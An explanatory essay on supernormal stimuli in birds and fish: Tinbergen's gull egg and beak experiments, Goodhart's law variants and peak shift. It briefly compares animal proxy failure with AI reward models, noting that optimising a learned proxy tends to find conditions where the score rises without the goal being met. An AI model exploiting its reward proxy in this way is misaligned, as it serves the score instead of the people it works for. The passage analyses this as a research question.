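# Supernormal stimuli and sensory exploitation: how animals' cues fail outside their natural range, and the comparison with learned reward models

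## Proxies, goals and stimuli outside the usual range

Some ground-nesting birds will try to sit on a much larger dummy egg instead of one of their own. Biologists call the dummy a supernormal stimulus, meaning one that draws a stronger response than the natural object for which the response evolved. The Dutch zoologist Niko Tinbergen and the Austrian Konrad Lorenz made the idea famous in the mid-twentieth century, and biologists have since looked for the same pattern in how animals choose mates, food and places to live.

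The parent bird needs its chicks to survive in order to reproduce successfully, but it cannot see whether an egg holds a healthy embryo. It can see how big the egg is. Surviving chicks are the goal, meaning the thing a cue or score ought to track, and size is a proxy, an observable cue that stands in for the goal. (The bird need not have any goal in mind.) The proxy works as long as bigger eggs tend to be better eggs. That link formed on a limited set of objects, the eggs that birds of this species lay, and this set is the usual range. Evolution can form such a link over many generations, and an animal can also learn one in its own lifetime. Engineers form one when they train a reward model, which learns from human judgements to score an AI system's outputs, so the animal cases can be compared with machines.

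### Why one feature can be enough

The dummy can fool the bird because the bird responds to so little of what it sees. In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, Tinbergen (1948) argued that innate behaviour responds to only a few parts of a situation, which he called sign stimuli, even where the animal's sense organs take in the rest. Many birds flee from a passing cardboard shape if it has a short neck, as a bird of prey does, whatever its wings, tail and colour look like. Gulls will incubate rounded objects of very different sizes and colours. In a case Tinbergen took from the ornithologist David Lack, an English robin holding a territory attacks a tuft of red breast feathers but ignores a complete stuffed young robin whose breast is still brown and spotted, although the stuffed bird looks far more like a rival to a human eye.

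Relying on a single cue works well in ordinary life. If nearly everything with a red breast in a robin's territory is an adult robin, the bird needs only redness to recognize one. The weakness is that someone can present redness, roundness or size without the features that normally accompany it, or present more of it than ever occurs in nature.

A stimulus is supernormal only if animals respond to it more strongly than to the natural object, and none of these observations shows that. A gull that tolerates eggs of many sizes may not prefer the big ones. Lack's tuft of feathers drew a stronger response than a brown juvenile, but a brown juvenile is a much weaker stimulus than a living adult in full colour.

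Tinbergen also reserved the term "sign stimulus" for innate behaviour, because he thought that many, perhaps all, learned responses depended on a different kind of stimulus situation. A broader definition, any feature of an object that triggers an animal's response, is more useful for comparing cases because learned preferences can also favour exaggerated stimuli over normal ones.

### Extremal Goodhart

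Economists and AI researchers call a problem closely related to the bird's Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about monetary policy. He argued that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody tries to use it for control. People have since stretched the law to cover almost any problem with a metric. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) tried to make it more precise by distinguishing four mechanisms.

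In their set-up, every possible state of the world *s* has a true value *G*(*s*) and a proxy value *M*(*s*). The chooser cannot act on *G*, so it picks a threshold *c* and accepts only the states where *M*(*s*) is at least *c*. Raising *c* means selecting harder on the proxy. A bird that takes the largest egg available does much the same thing.

In extremal Goodhart, a proxy fails because its extreme values occur in conditions where its usual link to the goal no longer holds. A hypothetical bird shows how this can happen without warning. Its response to an egg equals the egg's size *s*, in arbitrary units. The egg's value to the bird, on the same scale, equals *s* up to a size of 100 and 200 − *s* above that, perhaps because a sitting parent cannot keep a giant egg warm. Every egg this species lays has a size between 70 and 100.

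Within that range the proxy is perfect, and a biologist who measured every egg in the colony would find that response and value agree exactly. An egg of size 180 draws a response of 180, nearly double the response to the best natural egg, but its value is 20, less than a third of the worst natural egg's. Above 200 the value is negative, so the bird would do better choosing no egg. Sharper eyesight would not help, because the bird in this example already judges size without error. The proxy fails because the relation between size and value is different outside the natural range.

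How much the mistake matters depends on the alternative, and a modest exaggeration can be harmless or even helpful. If the bird's own egg has size 90 and a rival egg has size 105, the rival is worth 95, so taking the larger egg is still the better choice. The two eggs are worth the same when the rival reaches 110, and above that size the bird does worse by taking the larger one. In general, with one egg of size *a* inside the range and another of size *b* above 100, the larger egg is the worse choice once *a* + *b* exceeds 200.

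Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways extremal Goodhart can arise. The invented egg illustrates the one they call a change in regime, where the proxy relates to the goal differently above and below some boundary. Their own example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was built for. Someone who uses the gauge to predict storm damage will do well in ordinary weather but badly in a hurricane.

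They call the other variant model insufficiency. Here a single relationship holds everywhere, but the proxy is a simplified version of it that is accurate only near the observed cases. In machine learning this happens when engineers fit a simple curve because the more complicated terms are tiny in their data. Suppose the value of a second invented egg is *s* − (*s*/100)⁸ at every size *s*. The correction is about 0.06 at size 70 and exactly 1 at size 100, so "value equals size" is an excellent approximation for every natural egg. At size 180 the correction is about 110, and the value has dropped to roughly 70.

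With the second egg, very precise measurements of ordinary eggs between 70 and 100 would show a slight bend, and someone might work out from it what happens above 100. Such measurements would not help with the kinked one, however precise they were, because the eggs below 100 show no sign of what happens above it.

A change in regime need not do harm. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple formula for such a change, the goal equals the proxy plus one constant below the boundary and a different constant above it. Suppose the proxy is egg size, the boundary is 100, and the constants are 0 below it and −50 above it. An egg of size 101 is then worth only 51, but an egg of size 180 is worth 130, more than any natural egg. A bird that chooses the giant egg still benefits, even though size no longer predicts value in the usual way.

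Apart from the regressional kind, their two remaining categories involve someone acting on the world. In causal Goodhart, the chooser's own intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal, as when a teacher raises pupils' marks by altering the marks. In adversarial Goodhart, other parties exploit the chooser's reliance on the proxy for their own ends, as in the possibly apocryphal story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

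### When the proxy is merely noisy

Regressional Goodhart is by far the mildest of the four kinds. People easily mistake it for extremal Goodhart, because in both cases a very high proxy value overstates how well the goal is met. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so selecting for a high proxy value selects partly for the goal and partly for error that happens to raise the proxy.

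Suppose that a proxy is the sum of the goal and an error, which are independent and both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. When the proxy value is 2, the expected goal value is half of that, 1, because the goal and the error have the same distribution and contribute to the sum in the same way. At a proxy value of 4, the expected goal value is 2.

With the regressional effect, the goal falls further short of the proxy as the proxy rises, but the goal still rises. Someone who picks the highest-scoring case will be disappointed by the result but will still have made the best available choice. For the invented bird, however, every increase in size past 100 makes the result worse. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional effect as unavoidable because any inexact measure produces it. Extremal failure also requires a change in how the proxy and the goal are related.

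The steady climb in this example depends on how the errors are distributed. With normal errors, the expected goal value keeps rising with the proxy. But if huge errors are far more common than huge merit, a very high proxy value is mostly a sign of error, and the expected goal value can level off or fall back towards the average.

### Three conditions for an extremal failure

To call an animal's preference an extremal failure, one needs evidence for three things:

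1. The cue tracks the goal in the usual range.
2. The response persists or grows outside that range.
3. The responder's outcome gets worse there.

If the cue never tracked the goal, it was a bad cue even within the usual range. If the response fades as the stimulus becomes extreme, the animal has some protection, regardless of the extreme object's value to it. Each condition calls for a different kind of study. A survey of natural eggs and their hatching success helps show whether size is a good guide, while a choice test with dummy eggs helps show whether the response keeps growing. Finding out whether the bird ends up worse off requires counting chicks or measuring some other outcome that matters for survival or reproduction.

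It is tempting to skip the counting. The sight of a bird struggling to cover an enormous egg looks like proof of a mistake all by itself. But a strong response tells us about the proxy, and the damage is a claim about the goal. The invented bird responds to size in the same way however value behaves above 100:

| Egg size | Response | Value, if it falls above 100 | Value, if it levels off at 100 | Value, if it rises half as fast above 100 |
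|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 130 | 130 | 70 | 100 | 115 |
| 180 | 180 | 20 | 100 | 140 |

A choice test measures only the response column. The bird's preference for the egg of size 180 is a serious error according to the first value column, no better or worse than choosing an egg of size 100 according to the second, and the right choice according to the third. The strength of the response doesn't show which of these cases applies.

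Dummies add a further complication, because a plaster egg will not hatch whatever its size. When a bird abandons its own egg for a huge plaster one, the size explains why it prefers the dummy, but the dummy is worthless because of its material. To show that large size itself does harm, an experimenter would need to use real eggs that are too large, or at least measure the harm done by sitting on large objects. The harm also depends on the length of the test, since a bird that sits on a dummy for the whole breeding season loses its brood, while one that gets its eggs back after ten minutes may lose almost nothing.

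### Regulators and agents

The three conditions do not explain where extreme stimuli come from. In the dummy-egg case, a scientist brought one to the nest. A more general account must explain why cues drift away from what they track even when nobody is running an experiment. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) offer such an account in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, and call the phenomenon proxy failure. By "failure" they mean any divergence between proxy and goal, however slight.

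Their vocabulary adds two roles to the goal and the proxy. A regulator is the part of a system that pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting others, called agents. Their opening example is Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial officials who feared plague paid for dead rats, and later one cent for each rat's tail. People handed in thousands of tails, but rats without tails were soon running about the city, presumably free to breed, and some residents had begun to farm rats for the bounty. The government was the regulator, the rat catchers were the agents, the tails were the proxy, and the goal was fewer rats.

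Neither the regulator nor the agent needs a mind. In mate choice, peahens are the regulator, peacocks are the agents, and plumage is a proxy for the quality of the offspring. John and colleagues use "goal" in the as-if sense, as biologists often do, to mean that a peahen behaves as though she were maximising her offspring's fitness, whether or not she represents that goal. Agents need not be active either, as long as they can produce the proxy in more than one way and the regulator's feedback affects which way prevails.

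John and colleagues give reasons for using proxies despite the trouble they cause, and these fit the nesting bird rather well. Regulators often cannot observe the goal directly, just as the bird cannot see the embryo. They also cannot foresee all the consequences of a choice. And they have to rank the options, which pushes them towards a single scale such as size.

They argue that pressure towards proxy failure arises when feedback based on the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough to contain ways of raising the proxy, such as farming rats, that do little or nothing for the goal. They suggest that the more complex the causes, the less likely it is that the best way to raise the proxy is also the best way to serve the goal, though they add that nobody has rigorously tested this.

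The plaster egg is an odd case under these definitions. One can call the parent bird a regulator and the objects competing for its warmth agents, and there is a gap between proxy and goal. But plaster eggs leave no descendants, so the bird's preference for large ones does not make the next generation larger, and there is no pressure to widen the gap. There would be such pressure if the object in the nest were a living parasite whose survival depended on how strongly the parent responded.

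John and colleagues write that a proxy "can only reflect a finite set of environments", and this is the part of the theory most relevant to supernormal stimuli. For an animal, these are the environments in which its ancestors evolved, and for an AI system, they are its training environments. Possible future environments are unlimited, so some of them will break the link between proxy and goal even if change is random. Optimisation makes this more likely, because a search for high proxy values tends to find conditions where those values are easy to reach, whether or not the goal is reached too.

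John and colleagues do not call failure inevitable. Some proxies depend so closely on the goal that an agent can hardly fake them, and others remain informative even as their values inflate. They also expect a proxy to diverge less from the goal where selection acts on the regulator itself. Birds that lose their broods because they sit on oversized objects leave fewer offspring, so over time selection should favour birds with an upper limit on the size of what they will sit on. But this can begin only in a population that regularly meets such objects.

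## The dummy-egg and dummy-beak experiments

In the 1930s Otto Koehler and A. Zagarus offered false eggs to ringed plovers, which are small shorebirds. A ringed plover's own egg is pale brown with darker spots, but the birds preferred a white egg with black spots, a sharper contrast than on any egg they lay. Tinbergen later found that oystercatchers, which are larger shorebirds, would choose an artificial egg far bigger than their own. His book *The Study of Instinct* (1951) has a picture of an oystercatcher trying to brood one, which probably did more to make supernormal stimuli widely known than any published data.

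Most of the systematic work was on herring gulls. Tinbergen's group in Leiden studied them between 1935 and 1949 (Ruwet 1999, *L’univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*). A group in Groningen under Gerard Baerends, a former pupil of Tinbergen's, and Rudolf Drent then studied them for twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974.

### Choosing between two nests

It is difficult to establish which of two eggs a wild bird prefers. Noble and Lehrman (1940), in *Egg Recognition by the Laughing Gull*, tested this in a related species, working from two hides in a New Jersey colony of more than 500 birds. They replaced a gull's nest with two identical artificial ones, placed side by side so that each lay half on the old site. One held ordinary gull eggs and the other something else. Once the bird had settled, they swapped the two clutches and let it choose again.

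The experimenters swapped the clutches because gulls form position habits very quickly. In another test, a gull had chosen a deep nest over a shallow one. When the experimenters swapped the nests, the bird returned to the deep nest's old position, sat on the shallow nest for about ten seconds and then moved to the deep one. It did the same on every repeat. An experimenter who recorded only where the bird first sat, without swapping the nests, could mistake a position habit for a preference for one type of nest.

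In 20 tests, gulls chose between ordinary gull eggs and either gull eggs with coloured spots, smaller clapper rail eggs, or plaster copies of gull eggs. They chose the ordinary eggs every time. This was surprising in the six tests with plaster copies, which matched real eggs in size and closely resembled them in colour and pattern. Noble and Lehrman suspected an uncontrolled difference in colour or texture, or perhaps smell.

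A dummy may be less attractive than the real object to begin with, which affects what counts as evidence for a supernormal stimulus. If a gull prefers a large plaster egg to a small one, size affects its choice. But the large egg is supernormal only if the gull also prefers it to a real egg, despite any disadvantage of being plaster.

Noble and Lehrman also tested whether painted eggs would drive laughing gulls off their own nest sites. A laughing gull with normal eggs in its own nest ignores a second nest nearby, so they put painted eggs in the home nest and normal eggs in a second nest 12 to 32 inches away. In eight tests, only two birds sat on the painted eggs without first trying the normal ones. Several of the others eventually went back to the painted eggs, one after two hours of moving between the nests. The gulls' attachment to the site and their dislike of the colour were evidently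 of similar strength.

### Measuring with a gull's bias

Baerends and his students developed that idea into a much more precise test. According to *Baerends' eggs*, a University of Groningen museum page, he decorated about two hundred false eggs and took them to a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. Some were glass, some were square and some were enormous.

The tests relied on gulls' habit of retrieving eggs that have rolled out of the nest. The sitting bird reaches over the egg with its bill and rolls it back in. While the gull was away, the experimenters placed two dummies side by side on the rim of the nest, and they watched which one it retrieved first. The rim was a sensible place to put them. Noble and Lehrman's laughing gulls would roll eggs into an empty nest from at least 12 inches away, but when the nest already held eggs, they ignored anything more than two or three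 inches beyond the edge.

Many gulls favour one side of the nest. Noble and Lehrman cancelled this bias by swapping the positions of their clutches. The Groningen group instead used the bias as a measuring scale.

Suppose, for example, that a gull tends to take whichever egg lies on the left. Given two identical dummies, it takes the left one. The experimenter then replaces the right-hand dummy with longer and longer ones of the same shape, and the gull keeps taking the left one until the right-hand dummy is three-eighths longer than normal. The gull's preference for the left is therefore equivalent to an increase of about three-eighths in egg length.

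The experimenter then puts a brown dummy of normal size on the left and a green one of normal size on the right. The gull takes the green one, so green must also be worth at least three-eighths. The experimenter shrinks the green dummy in steps. If the gull switches back to the left when the green dummy is one-eighth shorter than normal, green is worth roughly four-eighths, because it made up three-eighths for the bad position and one-eighth for the smaller size. The experimenter can measure speckling and shape the same way, which puts every feature on a single scale of egg size, whereas a tally of choices would only rank the dummies.

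In this procedure, the experimenter uses each result to choose the next pair to show the gull. In a review of the second volume of *The Herring Gull and its Egg* (1982), which contains the Groningen group's work on egg preferences, Delius (1984) reports that the group likened this to "playing chess with the gulls". He found their case for the method convincing, but complained that they never explained the rules well enough for others to repeat the procedure easily, and that the printed test protocols suggested a good deal of arbitrariness. This is a weakness because an experimenter who picks the next pair by judgement could steer the tests towards an expected answer, even unintentionally.

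### What the herring gulls preferred

The size series ran from dummies half the length of a normal egg to dummies twice its length, all with the same proportions. The largest therefore had four times the surface and eight times the volume of a normal egg. Delius reports that the chance of retrieval rose with size, but the gulls also showed a second, weaker tendency to favour the normal, medium size.

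The Groningen group attributed this second tendency to fear, because of how the birds behaved towards the larger dummies. If they were right, a big egg both attracts and frightens a gull, and the retrieval score reflects only the net effect. It is therefore hard to say at what size the preference stops, since the attraction may have kept growing up to the largest dummy while fear made the gulls less likely to act on it. Either way, something partly limited the gulls' response to size, and it could have been a general wariness of large objects, unrelated to how they judge eggs.

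Among colours, the gulls preferred green, followed by brown, yellow, blue and red. Familiarity can't explain that order, because brown was close to the most common background colour of their own eggs and blue matched the bluish eggs that herring gulls occasionally lay. In Noble and Lehrman's tests, laughing gulls also reacted badly to red, and much less badly to blue.

The gulls retrieved a dummy egg more readily if it had a lighter background and darker, smaller and more numerous speckles.

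The best shape for a dummy was that of a normal egg. Broader or longer dummies did slightly worse, unless large size made up for it. Cylinders and prisms did worse still, though the gulls retrieved them and sat on them. Herring gulls evidently prefer exaggeration in size and speckling, but not in shape.

The University of Groningen page gives a simpler version, in which the gulls hardly care about colour or dots and respond only to shape and size. That conflicts with the colour order and the speckling results in Delius's review of the group's monograph. Size may well have had the largest effect, but colour and speckling also mattered, and the group's best dummy can't be explained without them.

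### How separate features add up

When the Groningen group varied several features of the dummies at once, it found that size, shape, colour and speckling each contributed to a dummy's attractiveness, and that these contributions added together. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, call this heterogeneous summation.

A made-up scoring system illustrates the idea. An egg gets one point for every eighth of normal length, so an egg of normal length gets 8. It gets 2 more points if it is green rather than brown, and 2 more if it is speckled rather than plain.

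| Egg | Size | Colour | Speckling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown, speckled, normal size | 8 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Green, plain, normal size | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Brown, plain, a quarter longer than normal | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Green, speckled, half as long again as normal | 12 | 2 | 2 | 16 |

The first three eggs look quite different, but a gull that responds to the total should have no preference among them. If features add, green should be worth the same two steps of size on a small egg as on a large one, so finding that green helped only on large eggs would show that the rule is wrong.

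The last row shows why summation matters for supernormal stimuli. An experimenter can strengthen each feature separately and then combine them in one object, even if no gull has ever laid such an egg. The Groningen group did this with a dummy 1.5 times the size of a normal egg, with normal proportions, a green background and dense dark speckles. Delius describes it as clearly supernormal compared with real eggs.

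This is the strongest egg result of the programme, because the dummy drew a stronger response than a real egg. The group's standard dummies, made to imitate natural eggs, had drawn a weaker response than natural eggs, much as Noble and Lehrman's plaster copies had. Enough size, green and speckling more than made up for whatever the dummies lacked. Delius thought that the monograph never properly explained why the standard dummies were less effective than natural eggs.

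The preferences were not completely fixed. Gulls that had to incubate a peculiar dummy tended to choose that kind afterwards, unless it went against one of their strong spontaneous preferences. Delius presumed that those strong preferences were innate. Noble and Lehrman were more careful, pointing out that nobody could separate learned from innate responses in wild birds of unknown history. They said a proper test would need first-time breeders whose eggs the experimenter removed at the moment of laying.

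### Did any bird desert its eggs for a giant one?

The experiments do not support the claim, common in popular accounts, that a bird will abandon its own eggs for one the size of a volleyball.

A volleyball, at about 21 centimetres across, is larger than any dummy egg in the Groningen size series. A herring gull's egg is about 7 centimetres long, and the series stopped at twice that length, or roughly 14 centimetres. The dummy that gulls clearly preferred to real eggs was only 1.5 times normal size.

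The larger problem is the word "abandoning", because rolling in a dummy first does not mean that a gull has given up the other eggs. When Noble and Lehrman offered laughing gulls a clutch of paler gull eggs beside their own, the birds hesitated, sat on the pale eggs, and then rolled their own eggs in with them.

Some birds in these studies did desert their clutches. According to Delius's review, the colours that herring gulls liked least also made them break off incubation. In New Jersey, Noble and Lehrman painted red bands on two of the three eggs in one nest. The next day, one of the red-banded eggs had been thrown out and the nest was deserted, although that bird had already shown fear of the hide, which stood only seven feet away. In both cases the birds deserted eggs they disliked, which is nearly the reverse of the popular story.

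### Chicks and the red rod

False beaks mislead gull chicks much as false eggs mislead their parents. A herring gull has a yellow bill with a red patch on the lower half. A newly hatched chick pecks at the patch, and the parent brings up food. In 1950 Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck published a long series of tests in which they held models of heads and beaks in front of chicks and counted the pecks.

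The most famous of their models is a long, thin red rod with three white stripes near the tip. Chicks peck at it faster than at a parent gull's bill, although it has no head, no yellow and no patch. It does have plenty of red, a thin shape and several sharp edges between red and white.

Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, tested the rod again with a closely related species on Flat Holm, an island in the Bristol Channel. She varied the rod's diameter and the number and width of its stripes, tested its features singly, and removed them one by one. Tinbergen and Perdeck had suggested that chicks prefer the rod because of the angle at which a chick crouching in the nest first sees its parent's bill. Her experiments gave that idea little support. They gave some support to the idea that the rod resembles food, because the chicks also chose food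 items that were red, thin or striped with white. She could not rule out that the response is a by-product of how the chick's nervous system works and has no use.

If the food idea is right, the chick pecks at the rod because it looks like a worm. Its mistake then comes from a feeding preference that may serve it well everywhere else, rather than from misjudging its parent by responding to the rod as an exaggerated beak.

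Arctic terns provide a less artificial example. Their beaks are plain red in the breeding season and black-tipped in winter. Cullen and a co-author (1964), in *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura and the Adaptiveness of the “Releasing Mechanism”*, found that chicks pecked less at a plain red model than at a red one with a black tip. More generally, adding a contrasting spot to a model beak increased pecking. The chicks therefore responded less to the coloring they would normally see at the nest than to the adults' winter coloring.

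Velando and colleagues (2013), in *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot on the parental bill*, tested how chicks respond to the ordinary differences among real parents, which none of the models above shows. They put spots of different sizes on a dummy head, all within the natural range. Even within that range, spot size strongly affected how intensely the chicks begged.

### The red patch and the black patch

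In his first experiment on the patch, Tinbergen showed chicks flat cardboard heads with yellow beaks and varied the patch's colour and position. Textbooks cite the experiment as proof that chicks prefer red, but *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) points out that in the data Tinbergen published in 1948, the chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one.

Tinbergen later decided that he had depressed the red-patched model's score by showing it more often than any of the others. He adjusted the figures to correct for this, and red then scored highest.

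Showing a model too often can have that effect, because chicks lose interest in a piece of cardboard that never feeds them. Suppose a chick pecks 10 times at the red patch and 8 times at the black patch when it first sees each, and pecks once less on each later showing of that patch. If the experimenter shows red seven times and black twice, red averages 7 pecks per showing and black averages 7.5, although the chick preferred red when both were new. Dividing the pecks by the number of showings does not remove the problem, because the extra showings are the ones with the fewest pecks.

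But a plausible explanation for an error does not show how large the error was. Tinbergen could have settled this by repeating the experiment and showing each model equally often, but he never did. His later accounts described the original experiment as if he had shown every model equally often.

Ten Cate, a biologist at Leiden, where a summary of the original results survives, traced the changes through Tinbergen's publications in an essay, also from 2009. He found that the accounts of when and how Tinbergen did the experiment, and of its results, moved further and further from the data. One possible reason he discusses is expectancy bias, the tendency of researchers to find what they expect. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of Ten Cate's who reproduces the essay's abstract on a blog, recalls that he thought for some time about what to do with the discrepancies before deciding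 he ought to publish them.

One of Tinbergen's own articles left out the black patch, which had scored higher than red. *Zilvermeeuwennieuws* (Tinbergen, 1955), a Dutch piece of news about herring gulls, cited his 1948 article for the finding that newly hatched chicks tend to peck at all red objects within reach, which may well be true. Tinbergen followed this with a letter from a ten-year-old girl in Cheshire, who had met a tame young gull on a coastal walk. The gull noticed a very red scab on her little sister's knee, stepped forward and pecked it hard. But the bird could already fly, so it was not newly hatched, and a single peck provides no comparison between colours.

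According to Machteld, some of ten Cate's students suggested repeating the experiments. They did so in two versions, using replicas of the original models. The first version copied what Tinbergen had actually done, showing the red-patched model more often than the rest, and red again did not come first. The second showed every model equally often, as Tinbergen had described but never done. This time the chicks pecked most at red, and the other models kept the same order. Ten Cate and colleagues also confirmed that the extra showings had caused a disproportionate loss of interest in the red model.

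Tinbergen's guess about what had gone wrong was therefore right, and his corrected figures agree reasonably well with the new ones. That does not justify the way he reported them, because for about sixty years the textbook result rested on an adjustment that could as easily have been wrong.

The correction also matters less for supernormal stimuli than it may seem to. A red patch on a yellow beak is the natural stimulus for a herring gull chick, so the patch experiment tested which features trigger pecking, not the effect of exaggerating them. The evidence for supernormal beaks comes from the red rod, and Ross-Smith's work on the rod did not depend on Tinbergen's patch data.

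### A strong response, but no count of chicks

These experiments clearly meet the second of the three conditions for an extremal failure, which is that the response persists or grows outside the usual range. Herring gulls preferred a large, green, densely speckled dummy to real eggs, and gull chicks pecked faster at a striped rod than at a parent's bill.

The first condition, that the cue tracks the goal within the usual range, is less clearly met than the standard account suggests, because none of the egg tests compared the hatching success of large and small natural eggs. Delius remarks that herring gulls, unlike some other species, face no selective pressure to recognise eggs very precisely. An egg-like object on the rim of a gull's nest is nearly always the gull's own egg. The bird's preferences may therefore have worked well for telling eggs from other things without indicating which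 egg was best. If so, a preference for large green eggs could persist because it made no difference.

The third condition is that the animal ends up worse off, and the experiments did not test this. The experimenters recorded first choices, retrievals, bouts of sitting and numbers of pecks. They did not compare the number of chicks raised by gulls with and without a giant dummy, or the growth of chicks with and without a red rod. Lasting harm to the chicks seems unlikely, since Ross-Smith found that they quickly adjusted their pecking with experience.

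Field biologists of the time knew how to count losses to predators. Black-headed gulls carry off the empty shell after a chick hatches, and *Eidoppen zijn gevaarlijk* ("Eggshells are dangerous"; Tinbergen, 1960) describes a test of why. Tinbergen and his co-workers laid out eggs with and without a broken shell beside them, and crows and herring gulls took more of the eggs with a shell beside them.

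## Why a response can be strongest outside the natural range

The gull experiments showed that a response can keep growing as a stimulus goes beyond anything the bird meets in nature, but not why. Biologists and psychologists have proposed several explanations, which differ in how far beyond the natural range the response should keep rising before it levels off or falls, and experimenters can measure that distance.

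### Mistakes that never happen

Staddon (1975), in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, proposed one-sided selection as an explanation. Suppose undersized eggs are common and rarely hatch, while oversized eggs never occur. Birds that incubate small eggs leave fewer offspring, so selection keeps the response to small eggs low. A bird that would readily sit on an egg twice the normal size is at no disadvantage, because it never encounters one, so selection does not act on the response to oversized eggs.

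The argument holds even if a few nests contain oversized objects, because an upper limit on the size a bird accepts can also cause losses. Suppose one nest in 10,000 contains such an object, and a bird with no upper limit loses its whole brood to it. Birds with no limit then lose 0.01 per cent of their broods on average. A bird with a limit avoids that loss, but if it judges size imperfectly, it will sometimes reject a large, healthy egg of its own. If it rejects one egg in 500, it loses 0.2 per cent of its eggs, twenty times the loss it avoids.

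One-sided selection explains why the response can keep rising beyond the size of the largest natural egg, but not why it does. The bird would do just as well with a response curve that levelled off at that size or fell sharply just above it. If nothing else shaped the upper part of the curve, we would expect it to vary more than the lower part between populations, and perhaps between individual birds.

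Some small cichlid fish live in empty snail shells, and they make a good test case because the shells come from dead snails and so can't evolve to suit the fish. *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions* (2020) describes an experiment that offered the fish printed replicas of shells with exaggerated features. The most common pattern was an open-ended preference, in which the most exaggerated replicas were the most attractive.

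Those replicas went up to three standard deviations above the population average. If a shell feature follows a normal distribution, about one natural shell in 740 is that extreme, so the preference extended to the edge of the natural range, and nobody yet knows whether it continues beyond that. The paper suggests testing larger replicas. It also argues that a preference for supernormal objects can evolve if, under natural conditions, the benefit of preferring slightly exaggerated ones outweighs the harm of sometimes choosing one that is too exaggerated.

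### Peak shift

In a learning experiment, the researcher knows what the animal has encountered and what happened when it responded, which nobody knows for a wild gull. In a 1959 study, H. M. Hanson rewarded pigeons with food for pecking at a 550-nanometre light but not for pecking at a very similar one, then showed them other wavelengths. According to *Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension* (Livesey and McLaren, 2009), when the unrewarded light had been 560 nanometres, the birds strongly preferred 540 to the rewarded 550. Their responding had dropped sharply by 530, however.

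After learning to respond to one stimulus and not to another, an animal responds most to a stimulus displaced away from the unrewarded one, an effect psychologists call peak shift. Hanson kept the rewarded wavelength at 550 nm and varied the unrewarded one. He found that the peak moved further when the two wavelengths were closer together. *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 1999) reproduces his results.

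The American psychologist Kenneth Spence had published an explanation in 1937, more than twenty years earlier. He supposed that reward builds a tendency to respond, called excitation, which is strongest at the rewarded stimulus and fades as stimuli become less similar to it. Responding without reward builds inhibition, which is strongest at the unrewarded stimulus and fades in the same way. Psychologists call each pattern of fading a generalisation gradient, because it describes how far a response spreads to similar stimuli. In his account, the strength of the animal's response to any stimulus is excitation minus inhibition.

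For example, let the rewarded stimulus have the value 10 on some scale and the unrewarded one the value 8, and let the net response be

*f*(*x*) = exp(−(*x* − 10)²/8) − 0.6·exp(−(*x* − 8)²/8).

The first term is the excitation and the second is the inhibition, which is a little weaker.

| Stimulus | Excitation | Inhibition | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (unrewarded) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
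| 10 (rewarded) | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 10.7 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| 12 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

The peak shifts because the excitation curve is almost flat near its top, while the inhibition curve is steep there. Moving from 10 to 10.7 lowers excitation by only 0.06 but lowers inhibition by 0.12. Further out, little inhibition is left to remove and excitation is disappearing too. Stimuli between 10 and about 11.4 draw a stronger response than the rewarded stimulus, and those above 11.4 draw a weaker one.

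The formula also reproduces the effect of distance between the training stimuli. With the unrewarded stimulus at 4, the peak is at 10.04, a shift too small to notice in an experiment. The peak moves to about 10.3 if the unrewarded stimulus is at 6, and to nearly 10.8 if it is at 9.

The point of strongest avoidance should also shift. The lowest value of *f* is about −0.24, near 6.4, so the animal should most avoid a stimulus on the far side of the unrewarded one. This shift is normally hidden because a pigeon cannot peck fewer than zero times. In 1965, Norman Guttman made it visible by first rewarding pigeons at 19 wavelengths from 510 to 600 nanometres, which raised responding everywhere, and then training them to tell 550 from 560. Ghirlanda and Enquist report that the low point clearly shifted.

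Peak shift requires the unrewarded stimulus to be on one side of the rewarded one. If unrewarded stimuli at 8 and 12 produce equally strong inhibition, they push the peak equally in both directions, so it stays at 10. *When time matters* (2026), a study of conditioning, used this two-sided arrangement and found no peak shift. The result fits Spence's theory, but according to the paper, an account in which people work out a rule also predicts no shift, because having unrewarded stimuli on both sides leaves no rule such as "the greener the better" to find.

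An evolved preference may work the same way if small, infertile eggs have acted as the unrewarded stimulus over many generations. Selection against preferring small eggs, without similar selection against preferring large ones, would then shift the peak response towards larger eggs. The response to an enormous egg should still be weak.

Zebra finches show something close to peak shift without being trained in a conditioning box. Young finches learn to recognise the sexes from their parents' appearance. D. R. Vos found in 1995 that males preferred a beak colour that differed from their mother's and was shifted away from their father's. The father's beak colour evidently acts like the unrewarded wavelength in a peak-shift experiment.

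A more recent test on bumblebees gave a weaker result. In *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* (2023), bees learned that stimulus C was rewarded and stimulus F was not, and were then tested on a series from A to F. They responded about as much to B, one step from C on the side away from F, as to C itself. The paper calls this a weak peak shift, although a tie between B and C is not a displaced peak. It could equally be an area shift, in which the peak stays in place but more of the responses fall on the side away from the unrewarded stimulus. *Endless forms of sexual selection* (2019), a review, treats peak shift, area shift and open-ended responses as separate possible outcomes of learning to tell two stimuli apart.

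### Why brighter can keep getting better

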